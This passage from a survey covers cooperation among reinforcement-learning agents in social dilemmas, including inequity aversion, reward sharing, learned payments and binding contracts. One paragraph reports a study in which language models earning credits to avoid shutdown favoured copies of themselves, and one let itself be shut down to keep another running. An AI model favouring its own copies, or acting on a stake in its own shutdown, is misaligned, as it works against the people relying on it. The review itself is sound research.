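| **Both choose B** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Coin toss between A and B** | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A gives the highest total reward, B gives the worst-off player the most, and the coin toss gives the highest Nash product. If one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to protect the worst-off, one agent will choose A and the other B. Both will then get nothing, even though both are trying to cooperate.

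Stastny and colleagues tested whether separately trained agents cooperate when paired, using LOLA and a form of tit-for-tat for Markov games. The tit-for-tat agent follows a policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare, and punishes its partner when it detects defection. In the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In two asymmetric bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if both pursued the same measure of welfare, and much worse if they pursued different ones.

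In one of these games, a variant of Coins, punishment made the problem worse. Two players earned the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefited more. Under a fairer arrangement, the other player could sometimes take a coin alone. Tit-for-tat agents that aimed for the highest total treated some of these moves as defection and punished them, even though the partner was following a fair standard of its own.

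The proposed remedy gives each agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one. If its partner seems to be following a different standard from the set, the agent picks again from the set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets shared no standard. The method requires agents to know each other's rewards, and the designers wrote both the set of standards and the procedure for switching.

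Flexible agents are also easier to exploit. An agent that accepts both standards will end up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only that one. In the example above, suppose that player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B, and that two flexible players are equally likely to settle on either. Leaving out the rounds they need to reach agreement, their payoffs are:

| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 accepts only B |
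|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts only A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The designers have the same incentives as players in a game of Chicken. Each does better with a stubborn agent if the other's agent is flexible, but if both build stubborn agents, neither gets anything.

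## Does it help to build in concern for other agents' rewards?

Instead of relying on punishment to change what an agent gains by its behaviour, a designer can change the agent's aims by adding a pseudoreward that depends on how the other agents are doing. Economists and psychologists call such concern for others a social preference. An agent that has one may clean the river or leave an apple on the tree even if nobody would punish it for doing otherwise.

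### Penalties for being ahead and for being behind

The best-known social preference in this field is inequity aversion, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 as a model of human behaviour. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues adapted it to Markov games. In the original model, agent $i$ values its reward $r_i$ at

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i .$$

Here $B_i$ is the average amount by which the other agents are ahead of agent $i$, counting zero for any agent that isn't ahead. $A_i$ is the average amount by which agent $i$ is ahead of the others, counting zero for any agent it doesn't lead.

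The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for earning less than others, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare them to envy and guilt. The $\alpha$ term leads to punishment, because an agent that is behind can close the gap by fining whoever is ahead. The $\beta$ term leads to restraint, because an agent that is ahead can close the gap by taking less or by doing work that feeds the others.

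In a Markov game, agents collect rewards at different times, so comparing them step by step would be meaningless. Each agent therefore compares running totals that fade with time:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t .$$

The penalty applies at every step while a gap lasts, so even a small weight matters. Suppose $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$ and an agent picks one apple while the others pick none. Its lead shrinks by 5% per step, and summed over all steps it comes to 20. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalties total 1, which cancels the reward from the apple. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 5$.

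They trained groups of five with one half of the formula at a time:

| | Penalty for being ahead | Penalty for being behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean Up** | Large gain, but most of the group must have the penalty | No gain |
| **Harvest** | Small gain, even when all five have it | Large gain, even when only one of the five has it |

In Clean Up, two of the five agents that disliked being ahead regularly cleaned the river. Cleaning was the quickest way for them to reduce their penalty for being ahead, since it made apples grow for everyone else. Disliking being behind had no effect there, because fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind fined the others when they overharvested, which was enough to keep the apples growing. But the fines used up much of the extra reward, so the group's total reward rose much less than the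 number of apples it ate.

Part of the benefit comes from timing. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the improvement disappeared in both games. Without the delay, the penalty arrives long before the damage, like the punishments for eating the poisonous berry, so an agent can connect it with what it has just done.

### Altruism and fairness together

Disliking inequality is not the same as wanting others to do well, since a group can be equal and poor. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines the two motives for a pair of agents, by training each of them to maximise

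$$u = \big(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the agent's own return (not the envy weight above), and a lower $\rho$ means a stronger dislike of unequal returns. In Clean Up, the researchers used $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$. An agent with these settings assigns a value of 8 to an outcome where it and its partner each get 8, but only 3.9 to one where it gets 14 and its partner gets 2, although the total return is 16 in both cases.

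Results are per episode of 1,000 steps. Equality runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1. In this version of Clean Up, half of all attempts to clean failed.

| Training objective | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: equality | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own reward** | 120 | 0.34 | 490 | 0.99 |
| **Average of both rewards** | 180 | 0.06 | 580 | 0.88 |
| **Inequity aversion** | 140 | 0.60 | 430 | 0.93 |
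| **Altruism and fairness** | 310 | 0.77 | 720 | 0.96 |

With the combined preference, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. Pairs that maximised the average always ended with one agent cleaning and the other eating nearly everything. When the researchers varied the two parameters, more altruism led to more cleaning, and more fairness spread the work and the apples more evenly without increasing the amount of work. Extreme altruism made the returns very unequal again. The Harvest figures come from a single random seed, and with only two agents, equality there was high under every objective.

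Xu and colleagues reach a similar mixture by another route. Each of their agents maximises

$$\log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j ,$$

where $V_j$ is agent $j$'s expected return. At $\alpha = 1$ all agents share one goal, the Nash product. Because of the logarithm, training divides the effect of an action on agent $j$ by $V_j$, so an extra apple counts ten times as much for an agent that expects 1 as for one that expects 10.

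In Clean Up, this shared goal produced about 120 apples per episode, three times as many as when the agents maximised total reward, and the agents ate similar numbers. When the researchers varied $\alpha$, the Gini coefficient stayed between 0.05 and 0.2. Agents with $\alpha = 0.7$ collected the most apples, while fully altruistic agents collected the fewest and had the least equal distribution. Xu and colleagues suggest that fully altruistic agents, like those with a common reward, had trouble telling which of their actions helped. They also acknowledge that seven agents were too few to make apples truly scarce.

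They also work out how much altruism makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma:

$$\alpha \geq \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}.$$

For payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1, the threshold is 0.29, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium at that value. Like the Nash product, the threshold depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale, so adding 10 to every payoff raises it to 0.55.

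### When equal rewards are the wrong target

All of these agents have the same abilities and the same rewards for the same acts, so a gap in reward is a fair sign that someone has done less than their share. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show what goes wrong otherwise. In one of their examples, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but the second has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence:

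| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects, the first serves three years and the second five. An inequity-averse first prisoner would then incur a penalty for being ahead, even though the second has just betrayed it.

The same thing happened in training. In a Harvest game with ten agents, five received a reward of 1.5 per apple and five received 0.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind whatever they did, and the penalty grew so large that they stopped moving and left the apples to the others. Demir and colleagues also tested social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio between its own reward and the others' average departs from a target, here equality. Both groups were already cooperating less than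 they could have, and this rule, which was meant to help, gave the low-reward agents a reason to attack the high-reward ones, and they aimed their beams at them.

The proposed correction measures where each agent's running total falls between the lowest and highest values that agent has had so far, and compares those positions instead of raw rewards. In the prisoners' example, this puts the betrayed prisoner at 0 and the betrayer at 1. Designers can also give a heavier social penalty to agents whose actions affect others more. Each agent learns how the others are doing only from the agents it can see, which pass on what they know about the rest.

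In Harvest, the corrected versions raised returns, made harvesting more sustainable and ended the targeted attacks. In an unequal version of Coins, self-interested agents took every coin they could and earned an average reward of about zero. Agents with the corrected preferences learned to take only coins of their own colour, and did so sooner than agents with the original preferences. The correction is not meant to make rewards equal, and two agents that pick 100 apples each still earn 150 and 50. One weakness is that the scale reflects the rewards an agent has experienced, not the rewards it could achieve, so an agent that has always done badly may seem satisfied with very little.

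Total reward can be just as poor a guide here. In the unequal Coins game, the well-paid agent gains 1.5 by taking its partner's coin and the partner loses 1, which adds 0.5 to the total. The partner would also have added 0.5 by taking the coin itself, so the theft doesn't lower total reward.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Most social preferences require agents to know the others' rewards, which agents from rival companies usually can't see. Mohamed and colleagues therefore let each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it observes the others doing, to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. During training, agents still see one another's observations and actions.

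The researchers compared inequity aversion with simple benevolence, where an agent gains when the others' average reward rises. They trained each configuration afresh on eight random seeds that they had not used for tuning:

| Agents | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interested** | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| **Benevolent, true rewards** | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
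| **Benevolent, estimated rewards** | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| **Inequity-averse, true rewards** | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| **Inequity-averse, estimated rewards** | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

Clean Up had five agents and Harvest seven. In Clean Up, every social preference in the table raised the total reward several times over. Benevolent agents with true rewards earned the most, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest ate no apples. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards earned about 12% less in total but shared both the cleaning and the apples almost evenly.

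Surprisingly, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of other agents' rewards than with the true rewards. The agents that used estimates also had a forecast of how well each agent was about to do, which probably explains much of the difference. Without a forecast, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner, and a strong penalty for being ahead can stop agents from eating at all. But when agents could see only the area around them, the forecast misled them, and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. Benevolent agents that used estimates kept cooperating.

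In Harvest, inequity-averse agents with true rewards averaged far below zero, which only fines can cause. Although results varied enormously between runs, this contrasts with the 2018 result in the same game, where one such agent in five was enough to help. The other social preferences in the table raised Harvest's total, but all of them left the poorest agent worse off than self-interest did.

Escape Room shows the conflict between total reward and equality most clearly. The best agents with estimated rewards reached the maximum total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time. When the researchers added a record of who had gained in earlier episodes, the agents shared the work of pulling the lever, but the total fell to about a quarter of the maximum because they had no way to know whose turn it was.

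### Why would anyone build such an agent?

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) explains that people and companies delegate to an agent because it helps them reach their own goals. An agent that gives up reward for strangers serves its user less well, so a designer who wants the best return for that user seems to have no reason to build one. Selfish partners can also take advantage of such an agent. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", which is why a group in Clean Up needs so many of them.

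The one clear exception is the Stag Hunt, where an agent already does best by cooperating if its partner cooperates. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved that a designer who controls only one of the two agents can raise that agent's long-run payoff by making it care about its partner's. Suppose each agent gets 2 if both hunt, 1 if it stays home and −2 if it hunts alone. A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. An agent that weighs both payoffs equally hunts if that likelihood is at least 37.5%, because it also counts what its partner would lose by hunting alone. It therefore hunts more readily, and its partner learns to follow, which a partner in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to do. With five players, one caring agent at the centre of a star-shaped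 network could make a large difference, but in a group where everyone met everyone, even several caring agents sometimes did not.

A visible commitment can also pay, at least for a while. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that can do either. Some of these people are selfish. Others like to cooperate if they expect the same in return, but can't tell who else does. Choosing the restricted AI solves that problem, since everyone can see that its user will cooperate. Selfish people see it too, and defect. They earn more, so their share of the population grows, until too few cooperative people are left for the restricted AI to be worth choosing. Allowing people to refuse a partner can stop this decline: in one equilibrium everybody uses the restricted AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't.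 In other equilibria the selfish still gain. (The restricted AI doesn't care about anyone's reward. It simply can't defect, but an agent that always cooperates out of concern for others would be exposed in the same way.)

Developers have released models that act as if other agents' rewards mattered. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, put three language models in a simulated economy where each had to earn credits to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued a credit for nearly any other model as highly as one for itself, and let itself be shut down to keep another running. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave equal value only to credits for copies of itself and for models with similar goals, though it was more generous to others when future partners would learn of its choices. When the models were told in the prompt that they would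 be evaluated on the average credits each obtained, GPT-5.6 Sol became much less willing to give anything up, and Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its own copies. Perrault and Wilder warn that such dispositions change easily with the framing. Users may therefore be able to make an agent selfish just by prompting it to be.

The usual reply to the objection is that one developer or regulator may control the whole population, in which case there are no selfish outsiders to exploit the other agents, and the designer cares about the group's result. This reply holds for a company that runs all the robots in its own warehouse. The Clean Up results suggest that even such a company may do better by giving its robots social preferences than by training each one on the group's total reward.

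The reply is much weaker for a developer that sells agents to many customers. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose half of all agents come from one developer and always cooperate, the rest always defect, and pairs form at random. The cooperative developer's customers average 1.5, more than the 1 they would get if their agents defected too. As a group, they gain from cooperation whenever the developer's market share is above a third. But the other customers average 3, and at every market share an individual does better by switching to a selfish agent. A large developer therefore has a reason to build cooperative agents, but it will lose customers by doing so unless its agents can refuse selfish partners or its customers have no other developer to switch to.

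A regulator could rule out the alternative by requiring every agent to have the same preferences. But it would need a way to check those preferences, which current technical standards don't provide. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent Protocol, under which an agent publishes a card listing its provider, version and capabilities, but nothing on the card certifies how the agent will behave. The regulator would also have to choose whose rewards the agents should value. Two pricing programs that each valued the other's profit would keep prices high at their customers' expense, without any threat of punishment.

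## How much of its own reward must an agent give up for the group to gain?

A self-interested agent has no reason to adopt the concern for others that a designer might build in. It does have a reason to care about another agent's reward if it will receive part of it. Suppose all $n$ agents agree in advance that each will keep a share $s$ of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent $i$ then ends up with

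$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j .$$

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call this reward exchange. Unlike a pseudoreward, it adds no new reward, so the group's total reward changes only if the agents behave differently.

### The largest share an agent can keep

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one player's reward after the exchange is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
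|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5(1 − s) |
| **Defect** | 5s | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if $3 \geq 5s$, or $s \leq 0.6$. Against a defector, it is at least as good if $5(1-s) \geq 1$, or $s \leq 0.8$. Cooperating is therefore the best choice whatever the other player does if $s \leq 0.6$, although at exactly 0.6 a player facing a cooperator is indifferent. At $s = 0.6$, each player gives away 40% of its reward, but if both cooperate, each receives as much as it gives and ends up with 3.

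With general payoffs, the largest share of their own reward that players can keep is the smaller of $(R-S)/(T-S)$ and $(T-P)/(T-S)$. A stronger temptation lowers this limit. If $T$, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, were 5.9 instead of 5, players could keep only about 51%.

In the public goods game, contributing one unit changes the contributor's own payoff by $r/n - 1$ and raises everyone else's by $r/n$. The contributor keeps $s$ of its own change and receives $(1-s)/(n-1)$ of the change for each of the $n-1$ others, which adds up to

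$$s\left(\frac{r}{n} - 1\right) + (1-s)\,\frac{r}{n} = \frac{r}{n} - s .$$

Contributing is therefore the best choice if $s$ is at most $r/n$. With a multiplier of 3, each player can keep up to 60% of its own reward in a group of five, but only 6% in a group of fifty.

Sharing all rewards equally always works in games where each act of cooperation raises the total, because every agent receives the group's average, which rises with the total. With fifty players, each agent keeps 2% of its own reward. At the 6% limit, an agent keeps about three times as much of its own reward as it gives to each of the others.

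### Paying only the agents that matter

Willis and colleagues define a game's symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains each agent's best choice. It is 2/3 for both Chicken and the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs given at the start.

Equal sharing can be wasteful, since an agent also pays others whose behaviour doesn't affect it. The researchers therefore let agent $i$ give any share $t_{ij}$ of its reward to agent $j$, and look for the arrangement in which the agent that keeps the least keeps as much as possible:

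$$\max_{t}\ \min_i\ t_{ii} \quad\text{subject to}\quad t_{ij} \geq 0,\quad \sum_j t_{ij} = 1,\quad \sum_j t_{ji}\,\big(R_j^{C} - R_j^{D}\big) \geq 0 .$$

Here $R_j^{C}$ and $R_j^{D}$ are agent $j$'s rewards if agent $i$ cooperates or defects. The last condition must hold for every agent $i$ and every combination of choices by the others. This is a linear program, and its solution gives both the payments and what Willis and colleagues call the general self-interest level.

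They applied it to several larger versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In each version, defecting earns an agent 1 and cooperating gives others a total of 3. The table shows the largest share each agent can keep:

| Who benefits from an agent's cooperation | Who receives its payments | 3 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All others equally** | All others equally | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
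| **One neighbour** | All others equally | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| **One neighbour** | The agent whose cooperation it depends on | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Agents in larger groups therefore have to give up more of their own reward when the benefits of cooperation are spread across many others, but not when each agent depends on only one other. In an intermediate case, the agents form a circle and their effect on each other halves with every step of distance. Even in a very large circle, agents can keep about 43% of their own reward by sharing only with their two nearest neighbours. If one agent interacts with all the others and they interact only with it, that agent has to share its reward with all of them, and the fraction it keeps falls as fast as in the first row.

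Sometimes a group does best if some members defect. Willis and colleagues built a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. Equal sharing at 60% made all three such outcomes equilibria, but the players had no way to know which of them should defect. Naming the defector in advance solved this, but players could then keep only 3/11 of their rewards.

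The linear program also needs the full payoff table, which doubles in size with each additional agent. A 17-player game took 86 seconds to solve on a laptop, and each extra player roughly tripled the time.

### Thresholds in Harvest and Clean Up

Nobody can write out such a table for a game that lasts 2,000 steps. In 2025, Willis and colleagues therefore estimated the threshold by training agents, in three stages:

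1. They trained one agent alone, then added others one at a time. Each learned only from its own reward, so the full group started out with selfish habits.
2. They lowered the share that agents kept, step by step, and trained the agents for another 9,000 episodes after each step.
3. They took the largest share at which the group's total was not statistically worse than the best total at any share.

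Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder because agents will learn to cooperate only if the exchange is strong enough to move them out of a selfish equilibrium.

In Harvest, groups of up to four agents kept the apples growing without sharing anything. With five to seven, the apples collapsed, because each agent bore a smaller part of the damage it did. The table shows average total reward for seven agents over five runs:

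| Share each agent keeps | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harvest** | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| **Clean Up** | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the threshold between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. For comparison, a seven-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2 has a threshold of 0.29.

The difference between the two games is uncertain because it depends on the p-value limit. The researchers counted a total as worse if the p-value was below 0.1, and for Clean Up at 0.29 the p-value was 0.06. At the more usual limit of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate. The method also compares groups only with the best group trained, and in Harvest even that group collected less than a single agent playing alone.

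In Clean Up, exchanging rewards changed how the agents divided the work. Before the exchange, three agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left once apples appeared and came back only when the apples stopped growing. Afterwards, one of the three cleaned full time and picked no apples. If each agent keeps 25% of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, and the other six pick 100 apples each, the cleaner ends up with 75 and each picker with 87.5. Sharing therefore gives the cleaner a reason to clean and leaves it with nearly as much reward as the others.

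The third game, Externality Mushrooms, is not a social dilemma by the researchers' definition. Green mushrooms split their reward among everyone, but eating one makes more of them grow, so even a selfish agent does well by eating them. Exchanging rewards slightly lowered the total reward. Agents trained from scratch in the full group still ate almost only red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, because the benefit of eating green ones came too late for them to learn from it. In the similar game in SocialJax, some of the loss under individual reward may also come from a failure to learn rather than a conflict of interest.

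### Two other measures of the conflict

Economists and computer scientists had measured the conflict before, in different ways. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a fraction $\alpha$ of the group's total to each player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ that makes an outcome with the highest total a Nash equilibrium. To find it, they compare what a player gains by deviating from that outcome with what the group loses:

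$$\alpha = \frac{\text{deviator's gain}}{\text{group's loss}} ,$$

taking the largest such ratio over all profitable deviations. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defector gains 2 and the total falls by 1, so the level is 2. In the five-player public goods game, a free-rider gains 0.4 and the group loses 2, so the level is 0.2.

An agent with this altered payoff puts a weight of $1+\alpha$ on its own reward and $\alpha$ on each of the others'. Reward exchange produces the same proportions if

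$$s = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+n\alpha} ,$$

which gives 0.6 in both games, as before. With fifty players, the selfishness level of the public goods game rises only to 0.47, and it never exceeds 0.5 however large the group becomes. So the very small share that agents can keep in a large group doesn't mean that each must care enormously about every other agent. There are simply many others to share with.

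The two approaches can give different answers because Apt and Schäfer require only that cooperation be an equilibrium, while Willis and colleagues require it to be the best choice whatever others do. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. But if a partner might defect, agents still need to share a third of their rewards before cooperating becomes safe.

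Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including a standard model of the tragedy of the commons in which players choose exactly how much to take. At the ideal amount, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's welfare but still benefits the taker. No finite concern for the group is therefore enough to make players stop exactly there, although a moderate concern can bring them close.

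The price of anarchy measures how much the group loses. For rewards, it is the highest possible total reward divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. It is 6/2 = 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 15/5 = 3 in the five-player public goods game. With fifty players it is still 3, although the share of its own reward that each player can keep has fallen from 60% to 6%. The size of the loss therefore does not indicate how hard it is to prevent. The price of anarchy also changes when the same amount is added to every payoff. Adding 10 in the prisoner's dilemma lowers it to 26/22, or about 1.18, but leaves the selfishness level and the sharing threshold unchanged.

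### Agents that learn how much to share

A designer who doesn't know the threshold can let agents search for it. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent control over how its own reward is divided among the group. Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward. Because every agent's shares add up to 1, the method never creates or destroys reward.

The aim is to lower the price of anarchy, but an agent can't compute this during training. The researchers derived an upper bound for small changes in behaviour, which each agent can estimate from its own results. It leads to a simple rule: keep the current division while results improve, and change it when they get worse. In reinforcement learning, an agent follows these steps:

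1. It changes its division slightly in a random direction and keeps that change for a randomly chosen number of training steps, $\tau$.
2. It compares its average return during this trial, $G$, with the average from the previous trial, $G_b$.
3. It moves its division away from the random direction in proportion to $\max\big(0, (G_b - G)/\tau + \epsilon\big)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If its return rose by enough, this is zero and the division stays as it was.

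One test used a road network with four drivers. Without a shortcut, the drivers split evenly between two routes and each driver takes 65 minutes. With the shortcut, every driver saves time by using it whatever the others do, but when all four use it, each takes 80 minutes. Ordinary learners ended up at 80 minutes, while D3C learners averaged close to 65.

In Coins, D3C agents came close to the best total reward, although they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins before recovering. In five-agent Clean Up, they earned more than self-interested agents, individually and as a group. Agents trained on the group's total always ended up with two cleaning and three eating, while D3C agents took turns and all earned something.

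D3C also works in some games where opponent shaping can't. In an example from Gemp and colleagues, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. A player who chooses $x_1$ loses $x_1^2 + 1/(x_2^2 + \kappa)$, where $x_2$ is the other player's choice. Each player's choice affects how much the other loses but not which choice is best for the other. A LOLA player therefore can't influence the other's choice, and both choose 0. With $\kappa = 0.1$, each then loses 10, when they could have lost only 1.9 each.

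Willis and colleagues point out that D3C agents earned less than fully cooperative ones in the more complex games, and that a low price of anarchy doesn't help agents choose between several good equilibria. D3C agents start out nearly selfish and usually gain by the end, but their designers built in the sharing rule, so the agents can't refuse it at the outset.

### Paying others to help

An agent can sometimes gain by sharing its reward even if nobody shares with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose only the first player promises to share, giving 40% of its reward to the second. The first player still does best by defecting. But the second player now gets $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ by cooperating against a defector and only $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$ by defecting. The first player keeps 3 and the second gets 2, so both do better than the 1 each they would get without sharing.

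Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, had agents learn which actions by others to reward. They point out that adding a "give reward" action isn't enough. Like a fine, a reward from another agent changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually over several episodes, so ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't credit the giver for the change.

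Their agents, called LIO, each have a separate neural network that sets the payments. The recipients first learn from the payments they received, and then everyone plays again. Each payer adjusts its network according to how much better it did in the second round, minus a penalty for the amount it paid. The calculation traces the effect of each payment through the recipient's learning update, so a payer needs to know or estimate how the others learn.

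Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when they can compute these updates exactly. In Escape Room, where some agents must pull a lever so that others can leave, LIO agents consistently reached the highest total reward. In Clean Up, they found a nearly optimal division of labour, although Gemp and colleagues note that this was a very restricted version of the game.

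However, when one agent gives reward to another, the recipient's reward rises, but the amount isn't subtracted from the reward used to train the giver's policy. It counts only as an adjustable penalty in training the network that sets how much to give. Total reward from the environment is therefore the right measure here, because adding the reward agents give each other would count reward that nobody gave up.

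More recent experiments also found that payments help. In *History Matters* (2026), two Q-learning agents took turns having the chance to help each other. Both learned to refuse when there were no payments, but helped at every opportunity when the other agent paid one unit for the help. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) tested payments in random networks of agents, where an agent that departed from an agreed strategy lost the payments it would have received. Payments raised total reward with both learning algorithms tested, and play approached equilibrium sooner. Calculating the payments added only about 5% to the running time with 256 agents.

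### Binding contracts

A voluntary gift can't make cooperation stable in a game that agents play only once, because when the gift is due, the giver does better by keeping it. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) therefore lets agents commit before they play. One agent proposes a contract, a rule for moving reward between agents depending on what happens. The rule applies automatically if every agent accepts it; otherwise, they play the original game.

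In the prisoner's dilemma, the contract could require a defector to pay the other player 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2.5 instead of 5, and cooperating against a defector earns 2.5 instead of 0, so cooperation becomes the best choice whatever the other player does. Both players accept the contract because they expect 3 each with it and 1 each without it. A fine of 2.5 would have the same effect on behaviour, but it would destroy reward whenever someone defected, while the contract's payment leaves the total unchanged.

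Christoffersen and colleagues proved that with a sufficiently wide choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats. The theorem applies to all Markov games in which agents observe everything, provided that only one agent may propose contracts. If two or more agents can propose them, one may use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting another's, and the total reward can fall below the maximum.

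The theorem does not guarantee a fair outcome. The proposer can require the others to give up some of their reward when they sign, and they will accept any terms that leave them no worse off than refusing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could end up with 5 and the other player with 1. The total is 6, the same as with fair cooperation, but only the proposer has gained.

The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents with PPO in five games. In Harvest, a contract could make an agent give some of its reward to the others for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. In Clean Up, the others could give an agent up to 0.2 in reward for each piece of waste it removed. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total reward at every group size, while self-interested agents and agents that could only give gifts did much worse.

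Ordinary training worked less well in Clean Up with four or eight agents, where the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. A two-stage method solved this by having agents first practise under randomly chosen contracts, and only then learn which to propose and accept. In Harvest and Clean Up, agents trained this way almost always did at least as well as a single controller choosing every agent's actions. The exception was two-agent Harvest, which is hardly a dilemma because the map has enough room for both agents. A single controller is a weak standard for large groups, since the number of joint actions it has to consider grows exponentially with the number of agents. The designers also made the task easier by deciding in advance which behaviour the contracts would cover.

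Binding promises can backfire too. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example based on Chicken:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total reward is highest, at 3, when only player 1 swerves. But player 1 can promise to give 20 units of its reward to player 2 if that happens. Player 1 would then lose so much by swerving alone that it always goes straight, and player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1, player 2 gets 0 instead of 2, and player 1 never has to give up the 20 units.

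Players can avoid this problem by making only small promises over many rounds and continuing only while everyone agrees. Each promise is then too small to remove the outcome they would fall back on if talks ended. Suppose both players get 0 from option A, while option B gives the first player 10 and the second −3. In each of six rounds, the first player promises the second another unit for choosing B, so B ends up giving them 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, they stop and play A. Geffner and colleagues prove that, with few exceptions, this procedure can support any outcome that has the highest total payoff and leaves everyone better off than the original equilibrium, but they do not prove that players will find it.

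### Who gives something up for good?

A rise in the group's total can leave an individual agent in quite different positions:

| Change | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma: both start cooperating** | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 2 → 6 |
| **Escape Room: agent 1 pulls the lever, agent 2 leaves** | 0 → −1 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 9 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: only agent 1 starts cooperating** | 1 → 0 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 5 |

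When both agents start cooperating, each gives up only the chance to earn 5 by exploiting the other. Symmetrical reward exchange leads to mutual cooperation if every agent takes part. An agent may still lose reward during training until the others change their behaviour.

In Escape Room, the agent at the lever loses reward even when the group earns the highest possible total, but any transfer between 1 and 10 from the other agent leaves both better off. Christoffersen and colleagues tested a larger version of this problem, in which an ambulance loses 100 for every step it spends in traffic and each car ahead of it loses 1. If seven cars each wait ten steps to save the ambulance ten, they lose 70 in total and it gains 1,000. Contracts that let the ambulance transfer reward to the cars greatly increased the group's total reward.

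An agent that already expects to get its way has no incentive to exchange rewards. In Chicken, a player who is sure that the other will yield earns 4 without an agreement and only 3 with reward exchange. People outside the agreement may also lose, as customers would if two sellers split their profits equally.

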